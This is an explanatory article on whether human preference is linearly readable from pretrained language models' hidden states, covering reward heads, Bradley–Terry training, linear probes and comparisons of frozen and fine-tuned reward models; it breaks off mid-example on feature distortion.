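# Whether human preference is already linearly encoded in pretrained language models

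## How reward models are built and what "linearly encoded" means

In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns only to predict text. The most likely continuation of a question is often not a good answer to it, so to make an assistant, developers train the model further on judgements about which of two replies is better. Many use a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score for the reply's quality. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its replies get higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

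To build a reward model, developers take a trained language model and replace the output layer that predicts words with a linear map that produces one score. Whatever the score depends on must therefore be linearly readable from the network's final layer, and researchers disagree about how it gets there. Pretraining may already separate good replies from bad ones along a direction that preference training only has to find, or preference training may have to build the features itself. A linear rule applied to a pretrained model may also pick up something else, such as length or fluency, that correlates with what people choose.

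The word "base" causes some of the confusion. Strictly speaking, a pretrained model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests, often using preference data, but many papers also call it a base model. Preference encoded in an instruction-tuned model may have come from that later training, so finding it there is weak evidence about what a model learns from text prediction.

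### From a reply to a score

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer updates these vectors, and the vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. To score a reply, the reward model runs prompt and reply through the network as one sequence. In a left-to-right model a token's state can depend only on the tokens up to and including it, so only the last token's state can reflect the entire reply. The model takes that state after the final layer, a vector h, and computes

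r = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with the same number of entries as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. The whole map is called the reward head, and w is called the reward direction. Replies score higher the further their hidden states lie along w. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the design to learning from human choices about text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and hidden states of 1,280 numbers, and set up the reward model as a random linear function of its final output, following the way Radford and colleagues had adapted language models to other tasks in 2018. Because w starts in a random direction, its direction after training comes from the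 preference data and the network's hidden states.

Later systems kept the linear head but changed the network beneath it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) added a randomly initialized linear head to a model that had already had supervised training on summaries. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used a model already trained on human demonstrations. So neither reward model started from a purely pretrained network. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023), Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, which is only pretrained, with Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B further trained on 52,000 demonstrations from a GPT-3 model. To their surprise, LLaMA-7B produced the more accurate reward model on every test set. They suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to the GPT-3 text. The result shows at least that a reward model can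 work without instruction tuning.

The recipe has changed little since. *CRISP* (2026), which models judgements of cultural propriety, adds a randomly initialised linear head to Qwen3 networks of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trains the head and network together. One exception is ArmoRM, a widely used open reward model. It has 19 objectives and a gate that weights them differently for each prompt, so it has no single reward direction for all prompts.

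### Learning scores from comparisons

The network is trained on preference pairs rather than absolute scores, because Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to score consistently and that comparisons were almost as useful. Each pair consists of two replies to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one.

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which has long served to rank sports teams, connects comparisons to scores. It gives each competitor i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p = e^r, where r can be any number, turns this into

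P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Training chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations and used a four-way version of this loss. With two options, the loss becomes the formula above.

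For example, suppose hidden states have only two entries. The preferred reply has h⁺ = (1.0, 0.5), the rejected one has h⁻ = (0.2, 0.9), and the current reward direction is w = (1, −0.5), with b = 0. The preferred reply scores 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the rejected one scores 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the observed choice is σ(1), or about 73%, and the loss is 0.31. The loss would have been log 2, about 0.69, if the two scores had been equal, and 1.31 if the person had chosen the other reply.

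Training then updates w using the gradient of the loss, −(1 − σ(Δ))(h⁺ − h⁻), where Δ is the score difference. Each pair moves w in the direction of its own h⁺ − h⁻, scaled by the factor 1 − σ(Δ), which is larger the worse the model ranks the pair. In the example the factor is 0.27, and one step of size 1 takes w to about (1.22, −0.61), which raises the predicted probability from 73% to 77%. The factor is one half at a tie and approaches 1 for pairs that the model confidently ranks the wrong way round, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is not quite right in describing it as largest for near ties.

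The formula rests on assumptions about people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states them explicitly. Every reply has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases on two replies follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution gives a different model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927.) All replies to a prompt therefore lie on a single line from worse to better, so no set of scores could fit a population that mostly preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

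Sun and colleagues also note that preference data is unusual because each reply typically appears in only one comparison. In Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, by contrast, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to estimate a separate strength for each model. One comparison is too few to estimate a reply's score separately, so a reward model has to rely on features the reply shares with others. Those features are the entries of the hidden state h.

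### The same arithmetic as a probe

Subtract the two scores in a pair and the constant drops out:

(w·h⁺ + b) − (w·h⁻ + b) = w·(h⁺ − h⁻)

The vector h⁺ − h⁻ is the pair's difference vector. In the example it is (0.8, −0.4), and w·(0.8, −0.4) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, which equals the difference between the two replies' scores. Scoring the difference vector gives the same result as scoring each reply and subtracting.

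If the network is frozen and only the head is trained, the hidden states become fixed inputs. The Bradley–Terry loss is then the loss of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to difference vectors without an intercept. Sun and colleagues trace this result to Springall in 1973. Interpretability researchers call a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen network a linear probe, and they use it to find out what information those states hold. A linear preference probe on the last layer is therefore the same as a reward head on a frozen network, and its accuracy on a pretrained model is also the accuracy of the reward model one could make by training only the head.

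Leaving out the intercept matters because every difference vector runs from rejected to preferred. Every example therefore has the same label, and a classifier with an intercept could reduce its loss by raising the intercept and ignoring the text. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by entering each pair twice, once with each sign. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, leaves the intercept out, so that swapping the replies exactly reverses the score. In an earlier version of Kirin's work, without that symmetry, a nonlinear evaluator had learned in large part to favour whichever reply came first. It was right on about 95% of pairs when the preferred reply was always first, but on only 19% when the order was reversed. Averaged over both orders, the figure was 64.7%.

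Kirin also trained linear probes on difference vectors and on single replies, and used both to rank 8,000 held-out pairs. They scored 61.5% and 60.8% respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Similar scores are expected because a linear probe's score for a difference vector equals the difference between its scores for the two replies. For the same reason, a linear probe cannot show whether a network represents preference as a property of each reply or as a relation between two. The network, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is not purely pretrained. Under an earlier, less careful protocol, a probe scored 55.5% on the base version and 56.5% on the Thinking version, again with no clear difference.

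### How small the head is

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the head that defines its reward direction has 4,096 weights. The network below the head has about eight billion. Full fine-tuning updates all of these weights together. A fully trained reward model may therefore rank pairs well because the head learned a good direction or because the network changed its hidden states to suit the head, and the final accuracy doesn't show which. Freezing the network and training only the head separates the two explanations, but produces a less accurate reward model.

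The separation is clean only when the head is linear. *OR Else* (2026) trains a reward model on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, but its head is a small nonlinear network of about a million parameters. The reward model reached 60–61% on its 8,000 training pairs. Because a nonlinear head can compute new features, even a high score would not have shown that preference was already linearly encoded in the frozen model.

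A head with 4,096 weights is small compared with the network but large compared with many datasets. If 4,000 pairs have linearly independent difference vectors, some w ranks every pair correctly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training pairs is therefore not evidence that preference is linearly encoded. The relevant measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, where chance is 50%.

### Whose preferences the labels record

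"Human preference" is a loose name for the labels in this field, because language models produced many of them. Six datasets appear repeatedly in the evidence.

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has labels by people. As *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes, crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful.
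- UltraFeedback has labels by GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected four replies to each of 63,967 instructions and had GPT-4 mark them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
- Nectar has labels by GPT-4 as well: 183,000 prompts with seven replies each, which yields 3.8 million pairs, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.
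- PRISM has labels by people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who rated replies in their own conversations on a scale from 1 to 100. Researchers turn these ratings into pairs.
- Unified-Feedback merges existing collections, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar among them, so its labels come partly from people and partly from models.
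- RewardBench is a test set with labels of mixed origin. In *RewardBench* (2024) the preferred reply may be correct code set against buggy code, a refusal set against a harmful answer, or a chat reply with a higher rating from a model.

The human labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. No reward model can come near 100% on such data. Cui and colleagues list two strong, fully trained reward models at 71% and 72% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A linear probe at 61% is about half as far above chance as those models, though the test pairs differ. The same 61% would be a poor result on code with a known bug, because those labels would be much less noisy.

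A probe that predicts GPT-4's labels has, strictly, found GPT-4's judgement rather than human preference. The two do overlap, since a reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on the GPT-4-labelled UltraFeedback dataset agreed with the human choices in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data 66.7% of the time.

### Three claims under one phrase

When researchers call preference linearly encoded in a pretrained model, they may mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before.

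1. Readability: some linear rule on the hidden states of a pretrained model predicts preference labels well above chance on held-out pairs.
2. Single direction: one prominent direction does this work, and it stays much the same from one topic or dataset to the next.
3. Reuse: the reward model that comes out of full preference training scores replies along that same direction.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) claims that preference can be read from a model's activations, and uses probes trained on a few labelled pairs to label many more. This use doesn't require any stronger claim about how preference is encoded.

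A linear rule can add up many weak cues, so preference can be linearly readable without a single prominent direction. For example, suppose a reply has 100 independent features, each of which picks the preferred reply 54% of the time. If the differences between replies on each feature follow bell curves, the plain sum of all 100 picks the preferred reply 84% of the time. A probe would find that sum and produce one vector w, as probes always do, though the network might have no feature for overall quality. A dataset whose labellers cared more about accuracy and less about politeness would yield a different w. When features overlap, quite different vectors can do equally well even on the same data.

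*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could predict a model's own preferences, rather than human labels, even at layers that didn't share a direction for them. By the second layer, a probe's predictions correlated with those preferences at about 0.6. But the probes shared a direction only from about layer 26 onwards; earlier layers encoded the information along different axes.

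Even if the pretrained model has a single prominent direction, the reward model may not reuse it. Full fine-tuning changes both h and w, so directions from before and after training belong to different sets of hidden states. If training applied the same rotation to every hidden state and to w, all the scores would stay the same, yet the new w could be at a right angle to the old one. Training could also leave the direction of w unchanged while changing what the network encodes along it. The comparison therefore has to cover both the vectors and what the network encodes along them.

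Although the reward formula is linear, it is hard to identify which parts of the network determine the score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two fully trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and split each score into each component's contribution along the reward direction (for ArmoRM, the average of its 19 directions). Nadaf then swapped components' activity between the preferred and rejected replies and measured how far the score moved. The average rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. A component can contribute a lot along w but matter little when replaced, perhaps because other parts of the network make up for it. Showing that a trained reward model relies on a direction from pretraining therefore requires intervening on that direction, since a probe can show only that the information can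 be read out.

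## The view that training selects a direction already present

On one view, pretraining supplies the reward direction, and preference labels only determine which of the network's many distinctions the reward head scores. If this is right, a small head and a few labels should be enough to predict human preferences.

### Why predicting text might teach preference

Much of what people write expresses evaluation, as when reviewers pan films, teachers mark essays, forum users thank or mock one another, and characters in novels resent how others treat them. To predict how such a text continues, a model has to track what the people in it want and approve of. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate this in *The Persona Selection Model* with a story that the purely pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that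 he wants it too, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible completion depends on both characters' beliefs, intentions and desires. Marks and colleagues argue that later training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters a model has learned to simulate. Their claim is about how assistants behave, but the same reasoning applies to reward models.

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that people discuss their values so often that a model learns them with almost no extra training, and that a simple function of its hidden states is then enough to score an outcome. As evidence, the essay cites the workable reward models that developers get by adding a linear layer or a small network to a language model, without much effort on the reward model itself. It adds that judging is generally easier than producing, just as checking a proof is easier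 than finding one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and hold that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward model. But they derive it from the model's output scores for the next token rather than from a linear reading of its hidden states, so their result isn't direct evidence for a reward direction.

The small size of the head is weaker evidence than it looks, because full fine-tuning also changes the network beneath it. The number of labels gives a better argument. Building a feature from scratch would presumably take many preference pairs, whereas a few hundred might be enough to identify one that already exists. This argument still works if a pretrained model represents many kinds of approval, as it may, since its training text comes from many people who disagree about what is good. The labels would then pick out the kind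 that the annotators share.

If this version is right, a linear probe on a purely pretrained model should reach most of its accuracy with few labels, and preference training should improve that accuracy only a little.

### Sentiment and wellbeing

The best-known early example is about sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a type that predates the transformer, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and was trained without sentiment labels. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its state, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. The classifier used very few units, and one of them alone tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film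 reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

The classifier also needed few labels. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it matched one fully supervised system with 11 labelled examples and the best one with 232, while each of those systems had trained on 6,920. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at its positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, the reviews mostly had the matching sentiment. This shows that the network used the direction to generate text and that the classifier was not just exploiting a correlation. No study of human preference in a pretrained language model has yet produced as clear a result.

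Product reviews are a favourable case, though, because sentiment is such a large part of a review that it helps to predict almost everything else in it. Radford and colleagues suggest that this is why the unit appeared. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, they found what they called a capacity ceiling. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labels grew ten-thousand-fold. With all 598,000 reviews it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of short word sequences. They suspected that a network trained on product reviews lacked concepts that matter for businesses, such as hospitality and atmosphere. More labels can help a linear classifier find a direction only if the frozen network already represents the feature.

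Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to human preference in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*. They used the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS dataset, in which crowdworkers ranked short scenarios by how pleasant they were. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt the gums. They turned each scenario into a vector with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and found the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. They used the labels only to decide which end of this direction was pleasant and where to put the threshold. This one direction ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older and smaller model, reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set of about 14,000 pairs.

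Pretraining may not be the only cause of the near tie. Text-embedding-ada-002 is built on GPT-3, but OpenAI gives its embedding models extra training that brings the vectors of related texts closer together. The dataset also favoured the principal component. Its creators designed the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so pleasantness is likely to be among the main ways in which their vectors vary, and Freire and colleagues count this as a form of supervision. Finally, 73.9% was an unusually high score among many combinations of model and prompt. An earlier write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), reported a best score of 68.4% for scenarios analysed singly and 73.7% for scenarios analysed in pairs. The later paper's 73.9% came from single scenarios.

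Accuracy also rose to 81.84% with 300 components instead of one. The first component held a good deal of the information about pleasantness, but many others held useful information too.

### A probe on preference pairs

*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to preference data. Earlier researchers had found that training a very small share of a network's weights can be enough to adapt it to a new task, and took this as a sign that adaptation mostly exposes what the network learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues therefore kept LLaMA-7B frozen and trained a linear probe of about 4,096 weights on its hidden states, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Their data consisted of 200,336 pairs from three public collections, including HH-RLHF.

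Li and colleagues sampled 48 replies to each test prompt and kept the one that the probe scored highest. GPT-4 then compared it with the preferred reply in the dataset. The selected replies won 50.1% of the time, against 37.9% for the same model without a probe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 45.0% from the same starting point. The linear probe's performance levelled off with about 20% of the training pairs. Probes with two or three layers did worse because they overfitted. Li and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that the linear probe had discovered a linear preference direction.

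That interpretation needs two qualifications. The frozen network had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which may have created or sharpened the direction. The early plateau is also less informative than it sounds, because 20% of the data is 40,067 pairs, nearly ten for every weight in the probe, and a linear classifier of this size has probably learned most of what it can by then. The plateau shows that more labels would not much improve a linear probe of these hidden states, but a different network, or the same one after full fine-tuning, might still support a better score. There was room for improvement, since for 91.6% of prompts at least one of the 48 samples would have beaten the dataset's reply, and the probe often did not select such a sample.

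### The same probe before and after preference training

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, by Alessio Galatolo and Meriem Beloucif, adds a comparison missing from the earlier work, between pretrained models and versions of them that had also been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They used models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each model, they recorded hidden states for preferred and rejected replies, trained a linear probe on at most 500 labelled pairs to tell the two apart, and used its scores to rank the replies in each held-out pair.

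Accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and peaked in the middle or later ones, at about layer 15 of 28 in Qwen 3 0.6B. A reward head reads the final layer, so on the frozen network it would fall slightly short of the best accuracy available. It made no difference whether the hidden state came from the last token or was averaged over the reply. But when Galatolo and Beloucif also averaged over the prompt, preferred and rejected replies were no longer distinguishable.

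The table gives the results for one model from each family. The last column shows how often an instruction-tuned version of the same model matched the labels when asked directly which reply was better.

| Model | Dataset | Probe, pretrained (%) | Probe, preference-trained (%) | Model asked to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | HH-RLHF | 58.2 | 57.7 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | UltraFeedback | 62.6 | 62.8 | 63.4 |
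| Gemma 3 4B | Nectar | 77.7 | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HH-RLHF | 61.5 | 61.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 60.2 | 62.3 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Nectar | 79.0 | 80.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | HH-RLHF | 57.7 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Nectar | 75.3 | 76.3 | 49.8 |

Probe accuracy depended far more on the dataset than on the stage of training. Probes on pretrained models ranked about 60% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly and over 75% of Nectar pairs. Probes on the preference-trained versions did better in six of the nine cases and worse in three. The differences were never more than 2.1 points, and the margins of error were between 1.5 and 4 points. As the selection view predicts, preference training did not make the labels on these datasets noticeably easier to read with a linear rule, although on PRISM it weakened the separation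 between preferred and rejected replies.

These models, however, are assistants trained to write better replies, whereas a reward model is trained to score them. Only the scoring objective directly trains the network to make preference linearly readable at its last layer. So reward-model training could still produce much larger differences than the small ones in the table.

Galatolo and Beloucif also considered whether the pretrained models had already seen the labels, since public datasets often end up in training text. They repeated the Nectar experiment with Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, four months before Nectar appeared. The probe reached 78.3%, about the same as with the newer models, so memorised Nectar labels can't explain the high scores. They don't specify whether they used the pretrained or the chat version of Llama 2, so the control is less useful as evidence about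 pretraining alone. The control also doesn't cover HH-RLHF, which is older than Llama 2. Leaked labels should raise accuracy, though, and the probes do worst on HH-RLHF.

Galatolo and Beloucif also report large effect sizes for the separation. They treat the annotators' 63% agreement on HH-RLHF as a ceiling on the probes' accuracy, though fully trained reward models have exceeded it.

### What 500 labels can buy

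Galatolo and Beloucif wanted to adapt assistants to groups of people for whom few labels exist. They trained a probe on 500 HH-RLHF pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and then trained assistants on the resulting data. As a baseline, they trained other assistants directly on the original 500 pairs. They used another language model as the judge. With DPO, the assistants trained on the probe's labels won more often than the baseline in four of five models, all but the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B.

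The advantage disappeared once the baseline had more real labels. In every model, the two approaches performed equally well somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labelled pairs, and the baseline was ahead with 5,000. For DPO training, then, 50,000 labels from a probe were about as useful as one or two thousand real ones. The probe usefully reduces the number of real labels needed, but a few thousand real comparisons contain something that it did not extract from its 500.

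A more surprising result, that probe labels can match or beat 50,000 original labels, comes mostly from IPO, a variant of DPO. It is poor evidence about the quality of the probe's labels, because label accuracy can't be the main reason an IPO model wins here. When Galatolo and Beloucif trained IPO models on random labels for Nectar and UltraFeedback, those models beat the ones trained on probe labels in all ten comparisons.

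Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative, because it gives both methods the same labels and measures how well each ranks held-out pairs. They trained a probe and a LoRA classifier on 500 labelled pairs, using Qwen 3 0.6B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps a network's original weights but adds small trainable matrices to them, so unlike a probe, it can change the hidden states.

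| Dataset | Linear probe (%) | LoRA classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | 75.3 | 85.5 |

On HH-RLHF, the probe and the fine-tuned classifier score too closely to separate. On UltraFeedback, the probe is probably better, which suggests that 500 noisy labels are too few to improve the hidden states and that leaving them unchanged was safer. On Nectar, the classifier scores ten points higher. Galatolo and Beloucif emphasise that the probe comes out ahead in two of the three settings, but the Nectar result matters more for whether training selects a direction already present. There, the same network with the same 500 labels ranked the pairs much better when training could change the hidden states.

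A head that only selected a direction in the frozen hidden states would not have gained those ten points, unless the probe had missed a much better direction. But the gain doesn't prove that LoRA built a new feature. The pretrained network may already have held the missing information in a nonlinear form, or in layers that the probe did not read, and training may only have moved it to where a linear head could use it.

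### Judgements that a model does not state

Asking a network directly often fails to draw out a judgement it may contain, as the last column of the first table shows. When asked, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with the labels about half the time on all three datasets, no better than guessing, while a probe on the same model reached 76% on Nectar. Automatically optimising the wording of the prompt left the model's scores essentially unchanged. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that small models hold preference information that does not reach their output.

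Li and colleagues had seen something similar with computer programs, where tests can show whether an answer is correct. They worked with Code-LLaMA-7B, a language model with further training on code, and selected one program from 48 attempts at each problem. When they asked the model to judge its own attempts, the chosen programs passed the tests 31% of the time, barely better than the 29% for a random attempt. Selecting with a linear probe, trained on attempts at 464 problems with an ordinary classification loss, raised this to 40%. A reward model fine-tuned with LoRA reached 34%. The probe reached 46% when its training loss matched how they selected programs.

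The probe has an advantage in these comparisons because it is trained on labelled examples of what the annotators liked or which programs pass, while the model has to infer the standard from the question alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from the labels rather than from information in the model that its answers don't reflect.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, avoid this problem with probes that need no preference labels. They show a model two texts, ask which is better on some quality such as coherence, and complete the answer once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They take the hidden state at the final token of each version, remove the average difference between the two answer words, and subtract one state from the other. The probe is the first principal component of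 these differences across many examples. It separates the cases where "Choice 1" is the better answer from those where "Choice 2" is, but it does not indicate which group is which.

Maiya and colleagues tried this on models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, using three datasets about text quality and three about common sense. In all but one case, the label-free probes agreed with human judgements better than the same models' answers did, and a probe on a small model usually beat a much larger model from the same family. Probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still. For the Gemma 2 models, they outperformed full fine-tuning on the same examples, although the researchers expect fine-tuning to overtake them when labels are plentiful.

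All of these models had been through instruction tuning and usually some preference training, so the results are not direct evidence about pretraining. The hidden states also differ from the ones a reward head reads. Maiya and colleagues take theirs after the model has read both texts, a question, and a proposed answer, so the probe may be detecting whether that answer seems right rather than scoring each text. Their results in Llama 3.1 70B fit this. Label-free probes from different datasets mostly pointed in similar directions, even though one dataset was about summaries of news articles and another about sensible endings for stories. Probes trained with labels pointed in almost unrelated directions from one dataset to the next.

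The models also did not appear to rely on the directions the probes had found. When Maiya and colleagues removed a probe's direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer and asked the models to judge again, their scores changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, changing the sentiment unit changed what the network wrote. Maiya and colleagues suggest that several directions may serve equally well, so that removing one has little effect, or that a model uses different features to express a judgement and to assess an answer already written.

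The advantage of probes over asking the model directly also shrinks as models get larger. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen 3 14B to judge, it agreed with 89.9% of Nectar's labels and 71.2% of UltraFeedback's, well above every probe in the first table. Those probes used smaller models, but Gemma 3 4B also beat its own probe on Nectar, by 85.0% to 79.4%. Freire and colleagues cite a score of 88% for GPT-4 on the ETHICS dataset with prompting alone, above the 81.84% of their best linear rule. GPT-4 produced the labels in Nectar and UltraFeedback, so some of the agreement there may come from habits that chatbots share. On HH-RLHF, which people labelled, even Qwen 3 14B scored only 47.2%.

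If prompting a model to choose the better of two replies matches the preference labels more often than a linear probe does, the model can evidently compute more about the labels than the probe recovers. This supports the claim that language models learn a great deal about what people (or GPT-4) prefer. It gives less support to the claim that a single linear direction in the model's hidden state for each reply captures those preferences, because a prompted model can read both replies together and compare them over many layers.

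The evidence for selection therefore supports the fairly modest claim of readability. With 500 labels or fewer, a linear rule can predict preference labels from a purely pretrained model well above chance, by about ten points on HH-RLHF and by 25 or more on Nectar. To show that training only selects a direction, one would also need evidence that a fully trained reward model gains little from changes to the network beneath its head. The ten points that LoRA added on Nectar count against that.

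## The view that training must build new features

On this view, the hidden states of a pretrained model hold only part of what a reward model needs, and preference training supplies the rest by changing the network. The case rests on comparing two reward models trained on the same preference pairs, one with only a linear head trained on top of a frozen network and the other with the network trained as well. If preference were already linearly available in the hidden states, training the head alone would be enough to capture it, and unfreezing the network would add little.

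In practice, unfreezing the network improves accuracy a lot once there are many preference pairs. With enough pairs, a linear head on a frozen network has roughly the best direction that the hidden states allow, and more pairs can help only if training can also change what the network computes. The view therefore predicts that, as pairs are added, accuracy will level off for the frozen network and keep rising for the unfrozen one.

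### Frozen and trained networks on up to 400,000 pairs

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, made this comparison with 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They started from gemma-2B-it, which is instruction-tuned, not purely pretrained. For the frozen classifier, they trained only a head. For the "full" classifier, they trained the head together with LoRA matrices throughout the network, so gemma's original weights stayed unchanged there too.

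They tested both on 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on two out-of-distribution sets. The first, HHH-Alignment, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The second, MT-Bench, records human preferences between models' answers to a fixed list of questions. All figures are the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback, frozen | Unified-Feedback, trained | HHH, frozen | HHH, trained | MT-Bench, frozen | MT-Bench, trained |
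|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 71.2 |

The results on Unified-Feedback match this view's prediction. Going from 40,000 to 400,000 pairs did not improve the frozen classifier's score but added 3.3 points to the trained one's. The gap between them grew from 3.9 points to 4.9 and then 8.3. With 8,000 test pairs, the margin of error on each score is only about one point. Yang and colleagues conclude that gemma's own features are not enough for learning preferences well.

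However, the pretrained features are enough for much of the improvement over chance. With 400,000 pairs, the frozen classifier, in which only the head is trained, is 13.8 points above chance, more than 60% of the trained classifier's 22.1.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, ran a similar comparison on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs with two larger instruction-tuned models. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the frozen version scored 63.0% on held-out pairs and the trained version 68.3%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they scored 66.6% and 69.3%. The gap was smaller for the larger model, but two model sizes and 1,000 test pairs are too few to establish that it shrinks with scale. It is also not quite clear what stayed frozen, since they write that they fixed the model's features and trained only "the nonlinear components", presumably a nonlinear head.

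Out of distribution, the results depended on the model. The frozen 8B version did slightly better than the trained one on RewardBench (74.9% against 74.1%) and HHH-Alignment (77.5% against 76.0%), while the frozen 3B version did worse on both, by nearly nine points on HHH-Alignment. Within RewardBench, freezing raised accuracy on safety and lowered it on reasoning at both sizes. Instruction tuning may have already taught these models to tell a proper refusal from a harmful answer, so a head could detect the difference without changes to the network. Telling correct code or mathematics from incorrect may have required training the network further.

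### How a random head can spoil good features

The frozen classifier clearly outperforms the trained one in one cell of the table above, scoring 68.8% against 65.1% on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to feature distortion, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

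This happens because the reward head starts out random. When the network is trained along with the head, each step on the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the preferred reply's hidden state in the direction (1 − σ(Δ))w and the rejected reply's in the opposite direction, where Δ is again the score difference. Early on, w is still close to random, so the network changes good features to fit an arbitrary direction while the head adjusts to those features. The features and the head end up fitting each other on texts like those in the training data. On other texts, the features have changed less, or differently, and the head no longer fits them.

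A very small network shows how this happens. Suppose it takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes one feature, h = a·x₁ + c·x₂, which the head multiplies by v. After pretraining, a = c = 1. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, so the pretrained feature already equals it and the best head is v = 1. But x₂ is 0 in every training example.

- With the network frozen, training takes v to 1, and the answers are right for all inputs.
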